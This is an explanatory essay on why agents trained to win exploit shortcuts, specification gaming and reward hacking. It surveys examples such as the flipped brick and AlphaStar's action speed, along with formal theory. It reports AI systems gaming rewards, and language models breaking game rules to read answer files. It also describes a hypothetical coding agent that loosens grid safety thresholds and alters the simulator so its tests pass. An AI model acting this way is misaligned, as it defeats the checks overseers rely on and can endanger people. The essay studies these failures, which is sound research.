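# Why agents trained to win exploit the advantages left open to them

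## What it means to win by a shortcut

An artificial agent can earn all the reward its designers offer without doing what they wanted. The designers choose a condition that earns reward, and training makes the agent better at meeting that condition, whether or not this achieves their goal. Researchers have seen this failure in video games, simulated robots and language models that write code. It is most puzzling in agents trained to win, because winning seems like an objective that nobody could specify incorrectly.

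### Agents, rewards and interfaces

In this literature, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and responds with actions that change it. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A reward is a number that the designers' code returns in response to what the agent does. In reinforcement learning, the method behind many well-known game-playing agents, the agent tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make those followed by higher reward more likely. The goal is to maximize the total reward over time, not just the next reward. The algorithm uses the rewards but not the designers' reasons for choosing them.

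Language models reach the same situation through more steps. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training process in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. Developers train a model on vast amounts of internet data, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. After training, a user can also give the model a goal in words, such as winning a game, with no reward attached at that point.

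A win objective is a reward that depends only on the outcome, such as +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. If draws are impossible and a policy wins with probability p, its expected reward is p - (1 - p), or 2p - 1, which increases only when p does. The length of the game, the quality of the plan and the number of mouse clicks affect the expected reward only by changing p.

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. They often have little choice, because the outcome they want may happen too rarely for an agent to learn from it or may be hard to describe precisely, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

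An agent's interface is the channel through which it receives observations and issues actions, including the limits on its speed, precision and field of view. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) examines whether contests between people and programs can be fair, and it treats input and output separately. On the input side, a person playing a strategy game sees one screenful at a time, scrolls to see more and clicks on a unit to read its condition, while a program may receive a structured list of every object and its status. On the output side, a program may react faster, aim more precisely and never have to press a physical button. (Players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM.) These differences hardly matter in a board game but matter much more in a real-time game. A human assistant placed the stones for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion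 Lee Sedol in 2016, and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player.

An unconstrained advantage is any way of improving the outcome that the reward, the rules and the interface neither limit nor penalize, such as speed when nobody caps it. A shortcut is a way to reach the rewarded outcome that bypasses the skill or result the designers wanted. The two can overlap. Extra speed that helps carry out a good plan is just an advantage, but it also becomes a shortcut when it makes the plan unnecessary.

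### Specification gaming and the flipped brick

Researchers call the general pattern specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Their "specification" includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main one. By then they had collected around 60 examples. The list shows that specification gaming happens in many settings, but it can't show how often, because nobody compiles the training runs in which an agent did as its designers hoped.

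In one example, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and set it on a blue one. The arm instead turned the red brick upside down and left it there. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick raises that face without any lifting.

The experiment comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017). The team first gave a reward of 1 for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. The arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a grasp followed by a stack. So they kept the reward of 1 for the stack and added 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 cm above the table. They assumed that this height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But at one stage the code measured the height from the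 wrong reference point on the brick, so flipping the brick was enough to earn the 0.25.

On those figures, a finished stack earned four times as much reward as a lifted brick. If the faulty version used the same amounts, flipping earned a modest reward that the arm could find early, less than the reward for stacking. Popov and colleagues report a related failure in which the arm held its brick without stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They also found that the reward for a finished stack was enough without partial rewards when practice runs started at points along the path of a successful attempt. This method requires a person or an earlier program that can already stack.

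Whether the flip counts as a fault depends on what the person running the agent wants. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher testing learning algorithms may take it as a good sign, since the algorithm found an unexpected way to earn the reward. Somebody who wants stacked bricks has a problem, which comes from the reward rather than the algorithm.

A second term, reward hacking, largely overlaps with the first and refers to obtaining high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed or checked. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) defines it using the true reward R, which is often unavailable, and the proxy R̂ that training uses. Reward hacking occurs when a policy maximises R̂ through loopholes and does badly on R. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in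 Reasoning Models* (2026) separates them, using reward hacking for what a model learns from misspecified rewards during training and specification gaming for what it does with a flawed task description once in use. Most authors do not make this distinction, but it is useful for language models, where a habit acquired in training may surface in a task that has no reward.

### Permitted advantages, exploited flaws and broken rules

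Behaviour that goes by these names falls into three cases, and they differ in what, if anything, has gone wrong.

The mildest kind of shortcut is the permitted advantage. The reward is correct, the rules allow the behaviour and the interface makes it possible, but the designers hoped to see strategy and got something else, such as speed. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar drew this complaint in 2019 for how efficiently it controlled many units at once, although its wins did not depend on any error in the code.

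A win objective measures winning exactly, but it is also a proxy. The expected reward is 2p - 1, where p is the probability of winning, so a policy that scores higher does win more often. But research groups that train agents to play games rarely want the victories for their own sake. They treat them as evidence of planning or of judgement under uncertainty. This is reasonable for human players, who have similar hands and eyes, so large differences in their results must come mostly from something else. A program with a different interface does not share those limits, and its victories may come from the interface. A reward for winning can't detect this because it checks only the result. Wang and colleagues make the same point about reasoning tasks, where a reward that checks only the final answer is underspecified because the true reward would also check that the process was sound.

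People who organise matches between humans and machines have faced this problem in practice. Canaan and colleagues cite the rules that Peter Stone and others proposed for football between people and robots. The rules aim to preserve the "essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at football and not at something resembling it. They don't allow a robot to run much faster than a person can.

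The line between skill and unfair advantage is partly a matter of convention. Strength is an outside factor in chess but is what weightlifting tests. Canaan and colleagues observe that organisers of human contests regulate the body, through weight classes and banned substances, but treat knowledge, calculation and steady nerves as part of a player's skill. Yet a machine that is better in those same respects can strike people as unfair. They add that a high rate of action, however unfair in a game, could be very welcome in practical work. Whether a permitted advantage counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the match was for. It may be one if the aim was to show strategy, but not if the aim was to win.

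An agent exploits a flaw when its behaviour depends on something wrong in the set-up. The flaw may be in the reward, as with the flipped brick, or with a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the race. It may be in the simulator, whose physics may permit movements that no real machine could make. It may also be in the opponent, which is part of the environment from the agent's side. An agent that always beats one particular opponent by playing into its blind spot has fully satisfied a win objective, but its record is mostly information about that opponent. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from environments that constrain the agent too little, because designers fix the first problem by revising the reward and the second by fixing bugs or enforcing unstated constraints. They call the boundary fuzzy, since reward and environment together define the task.

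The most serious case is the broken rule, where the agent does something that the rules or its instructions forbid, or tampers with the check that decides whether it has succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues explain that an agent outside a sealed simulator can affect the specification of its task, because every specification exists somewhere physical, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. They call manipulating the specification reward tampering, and designers commonly assume that an agent can't do it. A test that an agent has rewritten to always pass no longer measures anything, whereas an exploited flaw leaves the check working. The code that measured the brick's height still did so accurately, but from a badly chosen point.

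It is not always clear whether an agent has broken a rule or used a permitted advantage, particularly when the rules are in ordinary language. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games and gave language models access to a small file system alongside each game. For their main comparison of models, they told the models to follow the rules of the game but did not specify what else in the file system the models could read. A model that opens a file containing the answer has broken a rule only if the instruction implies that such files are off limits. The researchers left the instruction vague on purpose, because instructions to working agents are usually vague in the same way.

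### What "cheapest" can mean

It is natural to say that an agent trained to win takes the cheapest route to a win. The word covers three different costs.

A route can be a shortcut because it is easy to find in training. An algorithm can reinforce only behaviour that the agent has tried, so a route that random exploration soon finds has a head start over a better one that it almost never reaches. Flipping the brick was easy to find in this way. How easy a route is to find also depends on the learner. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

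Another is the effort, in steps, time or computation, of carrying out the route. An objective that rewards only winning does not penalize effort. Effort matters through limits, such as the 7.5 seconds that the robot arm had for each attempt, or a cap on the number of turns in a game. Within such limits, a route that needs fewer difficult steps succeeds more often, which raises p. Effort for a program also bears little relation to effort for a person. Hundreds of precise clicks a minute would exhaust a human player but may take a program almost no effort.

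The remaining disadvantage is the expected penalty, which is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the behaviour multiplied by the size of the punishment. Suppose a forbidden move raises the probability of winning by ten percentage points. With rewards of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, that adds 0.2 to the expected reward. If the designers subtract 1 whenever they catch the move, and they catch it one time in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the move still raises the expected reward by 0.1. If nobody checks, the expected penalty is zero, even if the rules specify a punishment.

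A shortcut can be easy to use but hard to find. An agent might need only one command to rewrite a scoring test, yet never do it in training because it has never happened to open the file. A shortcut that is easy to find and use can still be a poor bet under close supervision. Roth and colleagues offer some evidence that such factors matter in language models. In their games, models used the planted shortcuts more as the honest task became harder, and less when the shortcuts were harder to reach or the instructions forbade them, though forbidding them did not stop their use entirely. The experiment tested models that were already trained, so it is evidence about which route a model takes, but not direct evidence about what agents discover during training. The result also doesn't separate the difficulty of finding a shortcut from the difficulty of using it, because burying a file deeper increases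 both.

None of this requires an agent to intend to cheat. Words such as "exploit" and "gaming" describe how a behaviour relates to a specification, and the training loop produces such behaviour without giving the agent any representation of what the designers wanted. The robot arm, for example, had no concept of a stack. Dharna and colleagues write that one group of game-playing agents "did not know that this behaviour was undesirable"; the agents were maximising the feedback they received.

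Language models make the question harder because they can read the rules and write out their reasoning. Roth and colleagues report models that acknowledged the rules of a game in their written reasoning, dismissed the legitimate options and then used the shortcut. They also found that a model that had done this once almost always did it again. They take both observations as signs of deliberate exploitation, but concede that nobody can always tell whether it was deliberate, because an agent may open a file while looking around and a weaker model may trigger a planted bug by accident.

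## The theory of why optimisers use whatever is left free

Much of this pattern follows from how optimisation works, so theorists have studied it without asking what an agent intends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a much-repeated statement of the idea in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

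### When free variables go to extremes

An objective that ignores a variable gives an optimiser no direct reason to change it, but it can give an indirect one if that variable is linked to another that the objective rewards. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between task a and task b, and its reward is the amount of a that it finishes. Nothing in the reward penalises work on b, but every hour spent on b is an hour taken from a, so the best policy gives b no time, which is the lowest value possible. If the tasks had separate time budgets, the reward would leave the time spent on b undetermined, and it could take any value. The word "often" in Russell's remark is therefore needed, because variables are not always linked in this way.

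Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that even so, the remark is not obviously true. It probably holds when the objective pushes its own variables to values that would never occur otherwise. For example, an AI that makes widgets might produce 10 by conventional methods, 15 by an efficient process and 30 with new inventions, but it would have to dominate the industry to make 10,000. An AI that maximises output would benefit from that control, but one with a target of 15 seems not to, since it can use the efficient process and leave the rest of the world as it is.

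Armstrong then found a problem with the modest target. Random events make the output v vary. If the reward is -(v - 15)², the expected reward is -Var(v) - (E[v] - 15)². A factory that averages exactly 15 with a variance of 4 has an expected reward of -4. Spare capacity and control over suppliers might cut the variance to 0.01 and raise the expected reward to -0.01. Because the average is already right, an optimiser can gain reward only by reducing the variance, and it will push that to an extreme rather than the output. On his account, the danger arises when the objective is to maximise or minimise a quantity or to reach an unusual value of it, and it can also arise for an ordinary value when the world is uncertain.

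Training on a win objective maximises the probability of winning, so an agent that already wins 95% of its games still gains from anything that turns some of the other 5% into wins. This is true even though a narrow victory earns the same reward as a crushing one, which may make the objective look like a modest target.

The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known, and that real environments never are. This has some force for an agent that must act once in an unfamiliar world, because an untested extreme could turn out badly. It has much less force for an agent that trains in a simulator, where it can try an extreme setting thousands of times and keep it if it works. Uncertainty can also favour extreme values, as in the widget factory, where unpredictable output makes control valuable.

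### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the idea into a model with proofs in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In the model, a person's utility U increases with each of L attributes of the world. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s, limits which combinations of attributes are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so raising one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

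Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. The result always holds here, where Russell wrote "often", because the model assumes that the attributes compete for a shared resource and that the robot optimises completely.

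Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be suboptimal when an attribute is at its floor, because the floor may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be worth it. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation does cause harm. First, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. When both conditions hold, complete optimisation pushes utility below u, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever algorithm the robot uses. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because someone could construct an incomplete proxy, and a way of optimising it, that keeps bringing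 utility back to u or above.

Compactness also follows from a more intuitive condition, diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, the utility it adds per unit of resource must never rise and must tend to zero. The proof also needs U and C to be sums of separate terms, and the resource cost of each attribute to stay above some positive minimum. The robot then keeps adding to attributes that are already plentiful by taking from those that have become scarce.

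Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, with zero as the floor. This uses the whole budget, because 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and gives a utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and quality together by lowering diversity and well-being, utility climbs to 20, when all four values reach 5. It then falls to 16 when revenue and quality reach 7, and to about 14.1 when they reach 7.07 and diversity and well-being reach zero. The step from 7 to 7.07 raises the proxy by only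 0.14 but lowers utility by 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own version, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Optimising a bad proxy can therefore give good results at first, and somebody who checks only those results would have reason to trust the proxy.

Two remedies follow from the model. The robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, in which case a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. A speed cap in a game is a partial version of this, because it limits a variable that the reward leaves out. But designers can cap only the variables they have thought of, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement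 until those attributes matter no more than the rest, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If the robot may waste resources, the only instruction safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Why listing everything may not be enough

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still fail, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They take up Neth's (2026) criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out, when a proxy might include all of them in a simplified form. They therefore study proxies that increase with every attribute but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do.

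Suppose people value 2a + b and the agent's proxy is a + 2b, where a and b are amounts of two attributes that are never negative and total at most 10. People would choose ten units of a, which they value at 20. The proxy is highest with ten units of b, which people value at 10. The proxy gives both attributes positive weight, as people do, but an agent that maximises it eliminates the attribute people value more.

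Their general theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, optimising a proxy of this kind can reduce human value to η or lower exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and aims for both meals served and customer satisfaction. If its proxy gives them the wrong weights, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely. Including every attribute in the proxy still helps a little, because the agent ends up on the frontier.

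Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit brings human value to its minimum. In one version, the world has finitely many states, and designers can ensure only that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of them. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states, so a single error is enough. Their example is a railway junction where two switches give four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent could value the other three settings exactly as people do and rate the crash above them all. Ten switches give 1,024 settings, so designers would have to rule out an error rate of even one in 1,024. When the states are continuous, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the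 test is, because a proxy can match human values except for a very thin spike at the worst state.

The agent that flipped the brick exploited a small error of this sort, since the reward for height failed only when the brick was upside down. But the theorems show only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked proxy is not particularly natural, and that they have no result on how likely training is to produce one. Such a result would require assumptions about which value functions training tends to produce, and they make none.

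### Ten units of effort

Economists met a similar problem in contracts for human workers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) connects reward design to this work and cites Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 analysis of agents with several tasks. Suppose an employer wants two things done but can measure only one, and a worker has limited effort. With a larger bonus for the measured task, the worker loses more pay for each hour spent on the other, so effort moves to the measured task even if the worker doesn't dislike the other one. Goodhart's law is a broader version of this point, which the paper states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

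A win objective differs slightly because it measures the final result, to which strategy and speed both contribute. The agent still puts more effort into whichever contributes more per extra unit. Suppose it has ten units of effort to divide between strategy, x, and speed, y. Strategy adds 100√x to its Elo rating and speed adds 60y. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each wins.) The square root means that strategy has diminishing returns, while each unit of speed adds the same amount.

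The split is best when one more unit of effort would add as much Elo through strategy as through speed. The rate is 50/√x for strategy and 60 for speed, and setting them equal gives √x = 5/6, so x is about 0.69 and y about 9.31. The total gain is about 642 Elo, with 83 from strategy and 558 from speed. If the designers cap y at 2, the agent puts the other 8 units into strategy, which adds 283 Elo to the 120 from speed, for a total of 403.

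The uncapped agent's lead of 239 Elo means it would win about 80% of its games against the capped one. But it puts only 7% of its effort into strategy, while the capped agent puts in 80%. In a version of the game where speed made no difference, the uncapped agent would be 200 Elo behind and would win only about 24% of the time. Leaving speed free therefore gave the designer stronger play but much less evidence of strategy.

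The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If speed also had diminishing returns and added 60√y, the best split without a cap would be about 7.4 units of strategy to 2.6 of speed, and a cap of 2 would change very little. So speed displaces strategy this strongly only if the gain from each extra unit of speed stays high. This has to be measured for each game, and DeepMind's experiment on AlphaStar's action limit is one attempt to do so.

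The example also assumes that speed uses effort that could have gone into strategy, but some advantages take no effort. If a program gets two units of speed simply because its interface is fast, it can put all ten units of effort into strategy, for a gain of 316 plus 120, or 436 Elo. For a learning agent, the scarce resource might be training time or network capacity, and it's often unclear whether quick reactions use much of either.

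A free advantage can slow the learning of strategy by making it less necessary. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an agent that wins 98% of its games on speed alone already has an expected reward of 0.96, so better strategy could add at most 0.04. But against equally fast copies of itself, the same agent wins only half its games, and better strategy could increase its reward much more.

Whatever the numbers, a perfect optimiser never does worse when it has more options, because it can ignore the new ones. The uncapped agent could do everything the capped agent could, so its score could not be lower. But this is true only of the reward that the agent optimises. If the designers care about strategy, the extra option reduced what they wanted from 283 to 83.

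### When two rewards can never conflict

The models so far assume that the agent optimises completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask instead whether improving a policy on one reward could ever make it worse on another. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π' such that π' scores higher on the first reward and π scores higher on the second. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable and either can safely stand in for the other.

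Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks two plans in the opposite order from the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the owner values those plans at 1 and 2. Treating unequal rooms as equal can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner prefers the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can omit details as long as together they matter less than any detail left in.

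These cases are favourable because the robot has only eight possible plans. The main theorem covers much larger sets of policies, including the set of all policies that may choose actions at random. On such a set, if a proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is constant, they must rank all policies identically.

The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The value is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts, and policies further in that direction score higher. Two rewards that rank policies differently point in different directions, so some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Such a change is available if the set of policies has room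 for small changes in every direction. Ruling out policies that score badly on the proxy does not prevent this, because the near-optimal policies that remain still leave that room.

The outlook is better for finite sets, such as the set of policies that always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward, another non-constant reward exists that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on a single line, since on a line two rewards can only agree completely or conflict. The broader conclusion still holds outside this unusual case.

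A simple example is enough to show that a win objective can conflict with what a researcher wants. Suppose one policy wins 90% of its games with speed and no planning, and another wins 70% with careful planning. The win objective ranks the fast policy higher, but a researcher who wants planning ranks it lower. The theorem shows that small corrections to the reward will not remove every such conflict as long as the agent can choose from the full range of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must limit the policies, control the optimisation, or not optimise a reward at all.

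This definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a conflict between two policies even if no training run would ever reach either. It is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score counts as much as the reverse. Their example of a harmless conflict is an agent that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to happen. A hackable reward therefore doesn't always lead to hacking, and they write that some care had usually been enough to avoid it in practice so far. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

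*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from flawed rewards to flawed simulators. Here the reward is correct, but the agent learns or plans in a model that gets some consequences of its actions wrong. The model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. On large sets of policies, this is again essentially unavoidable unless the policies rank in the same order in both. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe imperfect model. The paper instead offers a relaxed definition that tolerates small errors, and a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid larger ones.

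### Objectives that judge only the outcome

A win objective is what Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist, because it rewards an outcome regardless of how the agent reached it. The alternative is to judge the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a result without knowing how to achieve it, but this also leaves the agent free to choose any method.

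In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which cuts outages, and then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Both steps raise the reward, and together they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could patch either loophole once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

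They make this precise by asking how much information a safe proxy must contain about what the designer wants. They compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. An agent that knows the environment well and optimises an arbitrary goal may do far more damage. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between these two baselines.

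If a fully capable agent is to stay above V†, the proxy must carry at least this many bits about the true reward:

(1 / p) × D(V† ‖ q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The number q comes from the mean plus half the standard deviation of the results of optimising an arbitrary goal, and D measures how far apart two coin-flip probabilities are. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the proxy must identify enough alternatives to include one that it can reach.

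How demanding the bound is depends heavily on the inputs. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for the coding agent, which includes all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Their extension relaxes this assumption by letting an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People and trained models generalise much more than that, and how much this would lower the bound is still unknown.

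The result also has limited relevance to ordinary games. An agent in a closed game has few ways to cause harm outside it, so winning by speed is not a catastrophe in this sense. The argument applies better to agents that act on real systems.

Marklund and colleagues then prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy is poor. They consider an agent that is rewarded for raising the proxy but penalised for moving away from a harmless starting policy. Under a mild condition, for any positive budget of information, some proxy and some amount of optimisation together outperform the harmless policy. The content example followed the same pattern, with utility rising from 16 to 20 before it fell. The theorem does not give developers a way to recognise the right amount of optimisation, and stopping early also gives up whatever a more capable agent could have achieved safely.

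### Why a learner may settle for the easy route

Real agents are always limited optimisers, so the head start of an easily found route can decide which one they end up using.

A small example shows how large that head start can be. An agent chooses among three actions, idle, easy and hard, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. At the start, it chooses them with probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001. In a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy in the direction that raises expected reward, the expected update to an action's score is p(r - r̄), where p is the action's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Here r̄ is 0.081. The update for easy is 0.1 × 0.719, or about 0.072, and the update for hard is 0.001 × 0.919, or about 0.0009. The update for easy is therefore about 78 times as large, even though hard has the higher reward.

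The gap comes from the starting probabilities. If all three actions were equally likely at the start, the average reward would be 0.6 and the update would favour the hard action by two to one.

The easy action's early lead also makes the hard one more difficult to learn. If the agent follows the expected updates in small steps, the probability of hard has dropped to about 0.0003 by the time easy reaches 0.99. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so hard is only slightly better than average and its update has shrunk to about 0.00007. Hard eventually overtakes easy, but only after a very long time. A real learner also works from samples of its own behaviour, and an action with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never coming up in 1,000 tries.

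This is how a learner, unlike a perfect optimiser, can do worse with more options. If we remove the easy action and split its probability between the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, the same updates bring the hard action to even odds hundreds of times sooner. A shortcut can therefore keep an agent from a better strategy just by being good enough and easy to find, even if it isn't the best way to win.

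A related effect occurs in image recognition. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term shortcut learning for neural networks that adopt decision rules which work on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. For instance, a network might identify cows by the grass behind them because most of its training pictures show cows in fields. The cause is similar in that several rules fit the training data and the network learns one that is easy to learn. One difference is that a classifier receives the correct answer for every training picture, while a game-playing agent must happen to try a good action before it can learn from it.

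An agent may also play honestly because it has not yet found an exploit that is hard to discover. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not the best available, so better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. They give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that had been a standard test for years. With an improved method, the robot learned to cartwheel, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

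## Matches between game-playing agents and human professionals

If an agent can use speed and sight freely, training it to win should teach it to depend on them. Matches against professionals are one place to look for this, because they show how much a very skilled person can do with two hands and one screen. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, is a well-documented case. DeepMind released replays of AlphaStar's matches, which list every command each player gave, so outsiders could count the commands and argue about how to interpret them.

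### Ten wins and one loss

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and scout for an opponent they mostly can't see. They call managing their economy "macro" and controlling units in battle "micro". A player with the smaller army can often win a fight through better micro.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then played against a growing league of versions of itself. Most agents earned reward only for winning. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that some also had an incentive to build a particular kind of unit, which kept the league varied.

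AlphaStar played its first professional opponent, Dario Wünsch (TLO), on 12 December 2018. It could play only Protoss, one of the game's three races, so TLO played Protoss too, although he competes as Zerg. He lost all five games. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar won all five games against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), whom DeepMind placed among the ten strongest Protoss players. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. In one more game during the broadcast, MaNa beat a new version that had to move a camera around the map.

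The December agents had no such camera. At each step the game gave them a list of all visible units, with each unit's position, damage and available actions. Their own units still had to be near an enemy to reveal it, but the agents could see every visible part of the map at once. They sent commands straight to the game as coordinates and unit identifiers, so they could not misclick. MaNa had to spend actions moving his camera. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, estimated that an agent makes about 1,000 moves in a game without camera movements and two or three times as many with them.

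DeepMind limited the agents' speed. Vinyals said that the caps were 600 actions per minute (APM) over any 5 seconds, 400 over any 15, 320 over any 30 and 300 over any 60, and that they came from human statistics. An agent could therefore take 50 actions in 5 seconds but only 300 in a minute, an average of 25 every 5 seconds. If it held back in quiet periods, it could act at twice that average rate in a fight. It could also use all 50 actions in a single second.

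The agent also responded to events with an average delay of about 350 milliseconds. David Silver, the other co-leader, explained that an average of 250 milliseconds of this delay came from the agent's own choice of when to look at the game next. The network's computation and communication with the game took about 50 milliseconds each.

### Averages and bursts

In its announcement, DeepMind gave AlphaStar's average speed as about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made the agent look slower than both players. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

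Korzekwa (2019) used the replays to examine those bursts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI. He measured APM in 5-second intervals. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower than MaNa both on average (180 APM to 270) and in its fastest interval (495 APM to 615).

But the two players were doing different things at their fastest. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa guessed he might have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It kept its units bunched as they moved into MaNa's base, killed the most vulnerable defenders first, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and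 then attacked the workers. Its peak of 495 APM is about 41 commands in 5 seconds, and most of them required precise timing.

An average over a whole match hides how fast a player acts during fights, because fights are short. If a player averages 500 actions per minute (APM) during 30 seconds of fighting in a ten-minute game and 163 APM the rest of the time, the average for the game is 180 APM, only 17 higher than if the player had also fought at 163.

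To get a human baseline for combat, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, then analysed 15 tournament replays that included them. For each player, he recorded the three highest peaks in the game and two to four stretches of fighting, and he watched the replay to judge whether each peak happened during combat.

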